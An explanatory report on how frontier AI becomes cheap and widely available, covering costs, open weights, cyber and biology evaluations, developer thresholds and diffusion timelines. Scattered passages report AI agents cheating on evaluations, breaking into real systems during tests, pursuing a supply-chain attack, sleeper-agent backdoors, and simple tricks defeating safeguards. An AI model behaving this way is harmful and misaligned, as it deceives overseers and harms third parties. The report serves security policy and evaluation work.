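# Securing a country against cheap, widely available frontier AI: the measures and the national strategy that coordinates them

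## How frontier AI becomes cheap, and why governments treat it as a security question

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at a given time. At the end of 2026 the strongest come from three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and people use them to write software, analyse documents and carry out long research tasks. Other developers usually match these models within months or a few years, and then sell the same ability for much less.

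Cheaper frontier AI is mostly welcome, as cheaper computers were. It becomes a security question when a model has a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting holes in software or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. While only two or three companies hold such a model, a government can contact each of them, but it cannot contact everyone who has downloaded a copy.

### Weights, and what a developer controls after release

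An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, a developer adjusts the weights, often for months and on thousands of specialised chips, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone with that file and large enough computers can run the model, and can also alter it by training it a little further on examples they choose.

Developers of closed models keep the file, and customers send requests to a service run by the developer or a licensed host. Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can add safeguards (measures that make the model refuse harmful requests, or that block them), watch for abuse, close an account or replace the model overnight. It can also sell different versions to different customers, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it released one model under two names. According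 to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup on a technical blog, Claude Mythos 5.2 is Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, at the same price, and only organisations that pass a verification programme can use Mythos 5.2.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, usually on the hosting site Hugging Face. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) separates open-weight models from "fully open" ones, which carry a recognised open-source licence such as Apache or MIT. The difference matters to a company building a product, but much less to a government worried about misuse, because the weights are public in both cases.

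After a developer publishes a model's weights, it controls little except the licence. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports two licence conditions, both commercial: companies that sell the model as a service and take in more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. Moonshot had to act against misuse before publication, and it did so by removing cybersecurity data from the training material. By its own account, this lowered the model's score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

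That restraint is easy to undo, because anyone with the weights can train the model on the kind of data Moonshot left out. Another downloadable model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, according to the comparison in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. This is one company's private test and the exact figures deserve little weight, but they suggest that the ability remained available despite one developer's caution.

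### Four routes by which a capability spreads

The most visible way frontier AI becomes cheap is through falling running costs. Developers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and the price of a given level of ability drops as chips improve and smaller models catch up with larger ones. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran its index of tasks in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at $1.27 a task against $10.04. The best results are still expensive. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its low-effort setting, for $0.98 a task, and reaching 58 cost ten times as much.

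Training gets cheaper too. In testimony to a US House committee, Fist (2025), of the research organisation Institute for Progress, estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold a year. At that pace, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two years and under $2 million in three, so many more organisations could afford it. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* points out that leading companies benefit as well, because a company with tens of thousands of chips can use better methods to build a stronger model. The most advanced models therefore keep improving while more organisations become able to train models that match earlier ones.

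Publishing a model's weights immediately makes it free to obtain everywhere, but running it still takes substantial hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro's files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, and ITHome says running them on a single consumer graphics card is practically impossible. Amazon's smaller open-weight model, Ergo, needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Only people who can buy or rent a powerful server can therefore run such models, but that is still a very large number of people. They need not rely on American chips, since Huawei has announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

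Others can copy or steal a model that its developer keeps closed. A rival can ask the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of doing this. A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model and can strip out its safeguards.

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million

Much of the argument about cheap AI goes back to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), in January 2025. Just Security judged that V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4, and that R1 apparently matched o1, also from OpenAI, at roughly 4% of the price. The most widely repeated figure was $5.6 million, which DeepSeek gave as the cost of the computing that trained V3. American executives had spoken of hundreds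 of millions, and the contrast shocked the stock market.

The two sums measure different things. DeepSeek counted the final training run but left out staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, all of which the American figures probably include.

It is less clear whether V3's final training run was unusually cheap. Just Security estimated that a final run for a GPT-4-level model should by then have cost about $3 million, because better methods alone halve training costs every eight months. By that estimate, DeepSeek was on trend or even a little expensive. Fist chose a tougher comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reportedly finished training about eight months before V3 and did about as well on benchmarks. He calculated that training Claude would have taken about 20,000 of DeepSeek's chips for three months, while V3 needed about 2,000. He too called falling costs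 normal for the industry. But a fourfold fall per year is only about a 2.5-fold fall in eight months, so a tenfold saving leaves a factor of four unexplained. DeepSeek's engineering may account for it, or the outside estimate of Claude's computing may be wrong. Neither comparison implies that a company could build a frontier model from scratch for $5.6 million.

DeepSeek's model weights were public. Fist told Congress that people had downloaded the company's models over 12 million times by April 2025, about half as many times as Meta's.

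Chinese developers kept publishing larger models. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, whereas V3 had trailed its closed equivalent by nearly ten months. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. K3.1 Pro is the same model after much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

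Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" and reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis ran that test independently and ranked Kimi first with 67%. But Kimi does not come close to the strongest models on science. It scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, against GPT-6 Astra's 63%. On a hard exam of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

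### The leading models at the end of 2026

The leading model changed several times in the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's index on 27 October with 58 points. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then took first place with 65, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Ordinary users rank the models differently. On Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemini 4 Carbon was first and Fable 5.2 eighth in the last week of November, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), but only 25 points separated them on a scale of about 1,500.

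Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on the October index with 46, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 at 32. If Fable 5.2's score comes from the same edition of the index, the best open model is now 19 points behind it. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* finds a longer lag on tests whose questions are private.

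On 1 December, Amazon (2026) entered the open-weight market with Ergo. By Amazon's own measurements, Ergo beats every other American open-weight model on seven coding tests but trails Kimi on some of them. On a set of tasks from its own businesses, Amazon scored Ergo at 65.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | $8 / $40 |
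| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | $8 / $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Closed | $4 / $20 from December |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | $2 / $10 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Closed | $1.50 / $4.50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open | $2 / $10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | $0.15 / $0.60 |

The closed models' prices come from TecAdmin, Kimi's from Metro Libre and DeepSeek's from ITHome. Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones, since OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Sol as Moonshot does for Kimi. Some Chinese models are also closed. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max only through its own service, while Amazon, Meta and France's Mistral publish weights. A government that banned Chinese models would still have to deal with open-weight models from other countries.

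### Benefits and dangers

Cheap and open AI does a great deal of good. The newsletter Interconnects describes a cycle in which closed models make new tasks possible and open models then make those tasks very cheap. Customers have told Amazon that open weights let them run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Amazon has a commercial interest in this claim, but the benefit is real. A hospital, for example, can keep patient records on its own machines. A downloaded model also never expires, whereas Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available only until November 2027. Researchers benefit too. According to Just Security, R1's publication gave outsiders their first detailed look at how a reasoning model works.

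The clearest danger is misuse. For example, Firefox's programmers publish security fixes in the browser's public code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw it repairs. A report of 29 October 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, each needing a single click from the victim, at a cost on the order of $1,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a closed model, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the same browser, and OpenAI offers it only to approved security customers, as PYMNTS reports. GLM-5.3 can no longer be restricted in this way because its weights are public.

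The model could also put the people who use it at risk. Its maker could train it to behave well until some trigger appears, such as a date or a sign that it is running inside an American organisation, and then to insert flaws into the code it writes. Fist and Just Security both cite Anthropic's experiments with such "sleeper agents" and warn that testers have no good way to find them. The experiments show that such training is possible, but neither source reports a published model that contains a sleeper agent.

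Fist concludes that American developers should release more open models, and he wants federal prizes for those who do. He doubts that testing models before release can stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because developers elsewhere will soon publish models with the same abilities. He wants companies to warn the government early, so that it can repair its defences before those abilities spread.

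### From separate measures to a strategy

A national AI strategy is a government's stated plan for AI, setting aims, responsibilities, money and rules across ministries. Cheap frontier AI makes one useful because the work falls to so many offices. Fist's proposals alone involve the American standards institute, the cybersecurity agency and the Department of Energy, and an economics ministry that wants cheap AI in every firm may undo what a security ministry is attempting. The tasks come in roughly this order:

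1. Decide which capabilities would do serious harm in many hands. Most would not.
2. Estimate how long each of those will stay scarce.
3. Choose whether to block its spread, delay it or adapt to it.
4. Test new models before release, and let defenders use them before the public does.
5. Protect closed models from theft and copying, and decide who may buy advanced chips or rent large amounts of computing power.
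6. Set rules for weights that anyone can download.
7. Use whatever time remains to repair software and to guard the physical steps towards a biological weapon.
8. Assign these jobs, pay for them, and weigh them against growth, access and independence from foreign suppliers.

The first two tasks need staff who can evaluate a model independently, and in early 2025 the United States had too few of them. Fist told Congress that even though DeepSeek had published its research, the government still had to rely on the company's own account of what its models could do. He asked for a standing team, including people who had built large models, to predict what foreign systems could do before their release.

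## Working out which capabilities are dangerous in many hands

Even a skilled government team cannot test models for every bad use, and most bad uses do little harm at national scale. Evaluators narrow the list by estimating marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.

The estimate starts with a harmful task defined narrowly enough that success or failure would be clear. "Hacking" is too vague, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, lists three more specific cyber scenarios that the company plans for: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions.

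The evaluator then measures uplift, which is how much better a person does the task with the model than with the other tools they have. A model that only repeats what is in a library book gives none. Last year's open-weight models are now among the tools everyone has, so each new model may look like a small improvement on the last, even though many small improvements can add up to a large gain for a novice. It is safer to also measure uplift against a fixed baseline, such as an internet search without AI.

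Some attacks need little besides the model, while others also need materials, equipment, money or practical skill. A model that removes one of these obstacles may still leave the attacker blocked by another. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a lack of laboratory skill, especially skill learned through practice rather than reading, is one of the main obstacles to making a biological weapon.

Finally, the evaluator estimates how many people could act. Suppose 10,000 people want to cause some harm, one in ten of them has everything else the attack requires, and a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. If only one in twenty of those 1,000 people can get the model, it adds one successful attack. If its weights are public and all of them can get it, it adds twenty. These numbers are invented, and the number of people who want to cause the harm would be the hardest to estimate, because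 people planning attacks hide their intentions. But the example shows why the same model can pose a small risk while its developer controls access and a large one once its weights are public.

### Simulated networks

Evaluators know most about cyberattacks because they can run them safely on their own computers. Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

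The simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A real intrusion involves many such steps, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

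In May, AISI tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In three of ten attempts, it also finished Cooling Tower, a network that imitates industrial equipment and that no model had completed before. These results, reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, show that a test result can go out of date even when the developer has announced no new model.

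The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. The model starts with some access to the network, no human defender is watching, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The results probably overstate the danger to a bank, but a small firm or town council with old software and no security staff may be much more like the simulation.

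AISI also tracks the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is uncertain by how much, because only six of the test tasks took a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

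### Attacks on real software

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went further than finding its way through a practice network. OpenAI's staff gave it the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find unknown flaws and use them to take control of a computer. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a build that lacked some normal protections, and in another 12 hours it adapted the attack to the official release. In a separate exercise, it gained full control of an operating system with extra protections switched on within 12 hours.

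OpenAI also hired an outside security laboratory, Irregular, which set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as it had with Sol. That matters for the spread of the capability, because an attacker who can afford three times as many attempts will get into more places. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

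Outsiders cannot easily reconcile OpenAI's browser result with Irregular's finding. The two may differ partly because OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 assistant copies of itself for more than a day, and the teams may also have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI has sensibly withheld the names of its targets while their makers repair them, so nobody else can yet repeat the exercise.

### How test scores go wrong

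A test can overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because the flaws were old enough to appear in the training data. In one case, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws, so exposure to the flaws in training cannot explain its whole lead.

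Models also cheat on tests. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. A score obtained by cheating is weak evidence of the skill being tested, so someone has to read the record of what the model did.

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is by limiting how many tokens it can use. AISI limits each task in its trend measurements to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models fairly. On the simulated networks it allows up to 100 million, and it expects that performance would improve beyond that. An attacker who can afford more tokens has no reason to stay within these limits.

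Safeguards can also hide a model's ability. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions on the practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons. Astra answered 63% correctly and refused many of the others. Counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90%, compared with 80% for experts. The 90% figure surely overstates Astra's ability, since the model would have got some of those questions wrong. But that figure may still be the better guide for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals.

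### Incidents during testing

Some evidence comes from attacks on real organisations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an earlier incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. During a routine AISI evaluation, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that others rely on).

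No criminal asked for either attack, so these cases don't show how often people misuse such models. They partly answer the objection to simulated networks, since the targets were real. The sum at the start of this section counts only people who want to do harm, so it leaves out attacks like these. OpenAI now plans for attacks that a model starts by itself as well as those a user requests.

### Novices in a laboratory

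Biology is harder to test, because the important question is what a person can do in the lab. Models already do well on written tests. OpenAI asked Astra 322 questions about solving problems in virology experiments, and it scored 56%, while 36 virologists averaged 22%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that kind of knowledge helps a beginner. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in research. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had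 used AI.

AI made no detectable difference to the main measure, which was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference just missed statistical significance.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At the lower end of that range, AI would have made success less likely. The upper end makes a tenfold uplift from those models very unlikely,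 which is useful for a government to know. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, even when they did not finish.

The way people used the models was part of the problem. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. The models also often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, and a beginner could not easily spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group's trust in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

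Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial measured uplift without some of the obstacles that a person acting alone would face. But the trial ended in August 2025, and the researchers warn against treating it as a worst case for newer models or more practised users. A government should repeat it with current models, a larger group and a preliminary trial to find out how many people succeed unaided.

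### Persuasion

Some harms, such as persuasion, have no single moment at which an attack succeeds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AISI, Oxford and two other universities, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

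The debaters shifted opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI shifted it about 13 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them closed only part of the gap. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation normally and 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell them apart.

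In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months after the opinion experiments, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the fundraisers nor AI had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months later.

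The four-part estimate fits this case badly. Persuading people is legal, and a charity and a hostile government would use the model in the same way. Any harm comes from small changes that add up across a very large number of conversations, many of which nobody would object to on their own. Cheap models make that volume possible because the persuader no longer has to hire people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use models to hold text conversations with voters.

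The persuader still has to get people's attention, though. The participants were paid to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and most voters would not give a stranger that long. A government would probably do better to watch who is reaching large numbers of people, and through which platforms, than to set a threshold for persuasive ability.

### The developers' thresholds

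AI companies have set capability thresholds for biology and cyber, and they promise stronger protections when a model crosses one. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. Anthropic calls its levels for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | The company's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (biology) | Give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Treats GPT-6 Astra as High, as a precaution |
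| OpenAI, Critical (biology) | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the engineering without people | Astra is below it |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon | Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | Mythos 5.1 is below it |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction | Astra has reached it |

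OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for Astra doesn't show that it is more dangerous overall than Anthropic's models, because the two companies set thresholds for different things. Both companies say much the same about their models in biology, that they can help with known weapons but not with new ones. The cyber rating is OpenAI's own judgement. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and by 1 September it had decided that the model met it. It then restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

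A judgment that a model is below CB-2 is less reassuring than it may sound. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it again held its view on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The definition has also changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, an outside record of company policies, CB-2 once described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now describes a model that can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but under a literal reading a model could meet the old definition and not the new one. Anthropic's remark about Mythos 5 suggests that this may already have happened.

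For a government worried about cheap AI, the lower thresholds matter at least as much as the higher ones. CB-2 concerns work that few people would attempt even with help, while CB-1 concerns people with basic training. There are far more such people, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot cut them off. In cyber, OpenAI defines Critical by attacks on hardened systems. A model that can break only into badly defended networks would fall short of that level, but in many hands it could still do a great deal of damage to hospitals, schools and small firms.

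## Estimating how long a capability stays scarce

A government that has identified a dangerous capability needs to know how soon people beyond the first developer will have it. If they will have it in five months, a two-year programme to replace old hospital software will finish too late, so the government also needs a faster measure. People can get the capability by training their own model once costs have fallen far enough, or by downloading one after a developer publishes its weights, which usually happens much sooner.

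### Cheaper training helps rich and poor developers alike

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the path from spending to model performance into two steps. A developer spends i dollars on computing and gets b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h describes how much computing a dollar buys. Training with those operations gives a model with performance p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i)), where f_a describes how good the training methods are. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a, so the same money buys a better model each year.

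Pilz and colleagues draw two consequences from this. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget buys higher performance, including for the richest companies. They imagine a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes some level. The biggest spender reaches it first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual, by which time the biggest spender is far beyond it.

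The leader's advantage can help defenders, for instance if its model finds software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The advantage shrinks when a task leaves little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one adds little. Pilz and colleagues also doubt that a lead always helps defenders in biology, where a very good protein model may not find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one.

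A policy can target the frontier, meaning whatever the best current models can do, or a fixed capability, such as finishing The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The performance effect keeps the number of companies at the frontier small, so a government can keep dealing with a handful of them. The access effect steadily increases the number of developers who can reach a fixed capability, so a policy of keeping it scarce can work only for a limited time. The developers' thresholds for biology and cyber are fixed targets too.

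### Putting a number on the wait

Pilz and colleagues do not commit themselves to a pace. If the cost falls by a steady factor r each year, a capability that first cost C dollars to train costs C/r^t after t years. Someone with a budget of B dollars can afford it when C/r^t = B. Solving for t gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

If C is $100 million, roughly the most that GPT-4 reportedly cost in 2023, and B is $1 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold, and the wait depends heavily on r.

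| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Years until $1 million is enough | Who estimates the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | Ho and colleagues (2024), for models from 2012 to 2023 |
| 4 | 3.3 | Fist, in his testimony to Congress |
| 6 | 2.6 | Nobody in particular; a middle case |
| 16 | 1.7 | An informal online analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, taking the median |
| 60 | 1.1 | The same analysis, taking a weighted average |

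Ho and colleagues counted only the computing for the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text, so their estimate leaves out cheaper chips and what developers have learned about the later stages. Still, older examples in Pilz and colleagues' paper point to similar rates. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of about 3.8 a year.

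For each score level on Artificial Analysis's index, the informal analysis found the models that had reached it with the least computing and measured how fast that minimum fell. This includes the later stages of training, so it is closer to what a planner wants. But estimates for individual score levels ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, and some rested on only two or three models. Critics also pointed out that newer developers may tune their models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. The analyst's best guess was about 20 times a year, with a likely range from 2 to 200. With that range, the formula gives anything from ten months to more than six years.

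DeepSeek's V3 provides a rough check on the middle case. It matched GPT-4 21 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Its final training run cost $5.6 million, compared with $100 million for GPT-4, so the cost fell by a factor of about five per year, close to the middle case. The true rate was probably lower, because the GPT-4 figure may include more than the final run.

Errors in C matter much less than errors in r. If the original model really cost $200 million, the wait at r = 3 grows by under eight months, whereas raising r from 3 to 16 shortens it by two and a half years. The wait also depends on the budget. An individual with $10,000 would wait 8.4 years at r = 3 and 3.3 years at r = 16.

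The formula assumes that everyone learns better methods at the same time, but leading companies now publish little about theirs, so others may improve more slowly. It also ignores the cost of skilled staff and failed experiments, and limits on who may buy advanced chips. All of these lengthen the period of scarcity, while distillation shortens it. Some dangerous models may never be expensive, and if C is already below B, there is no period of scarcity. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did.

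### Why published weights shorten the wait

Someone who downloads a model pays nothing for its training, so the formula should use the budget of the richest developer willing to publish. Suppose that developer can spend $50 million to match a model that first cost $100 million. The wait is then about 7.6 months at r = 3, 4.6 months at r = 6 and 3 months at r = 16. After that, the group with $1 million gets the model when everyone else does, instead of years later.

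The $50 million figure is invented, but the result is close to the capability lag that evaluators measure directly. They give the same tests to open-weight and closed models, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and count the months between the two releases.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

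The lag was larger on longer attacks. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence.

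The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one full attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 12 attempts on the network with Opus or 840 with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help if the model fails only some of the time, but not much if it cannot do one of the steps at all.

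AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their full capabilities. It also warns against assuming that open-weight models will match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before that jump.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

The first look at that question came later the same month, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI is part of the US government's standards institute. Their main test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and scores how far a model gets towards taking control. The figures below come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's news report on it, *Kimi K3 trails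 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws turned into full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. But it never succeeded on the hardest part of the job, where the leading models succeeded about half the time. A model that is only a few months behind on average may still lack the one ability a government is worried about. The institutes called the results preliminary because they could run only a few tests on Kimi K3.

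The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. An American official alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's models. If so, the training data would have included few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, safeguards on a closed model also make the abilities they guard slower to copy, at least for developers who rely on distillation.

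### Measurements since August 2026

GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai, soon narrowed the gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks by itself, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and would like governments to worry about open-weight rivals. But CAISI also examined the model in September and ranked it the most capable open-weight model on cyber.

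Epoch AI estimates a slightly longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several hacking tests into one index and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was out by late August, so if the lag is counted from its release, the model matches closed models from about February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore share Mythos Preview's best-known ability without equalling it overall.

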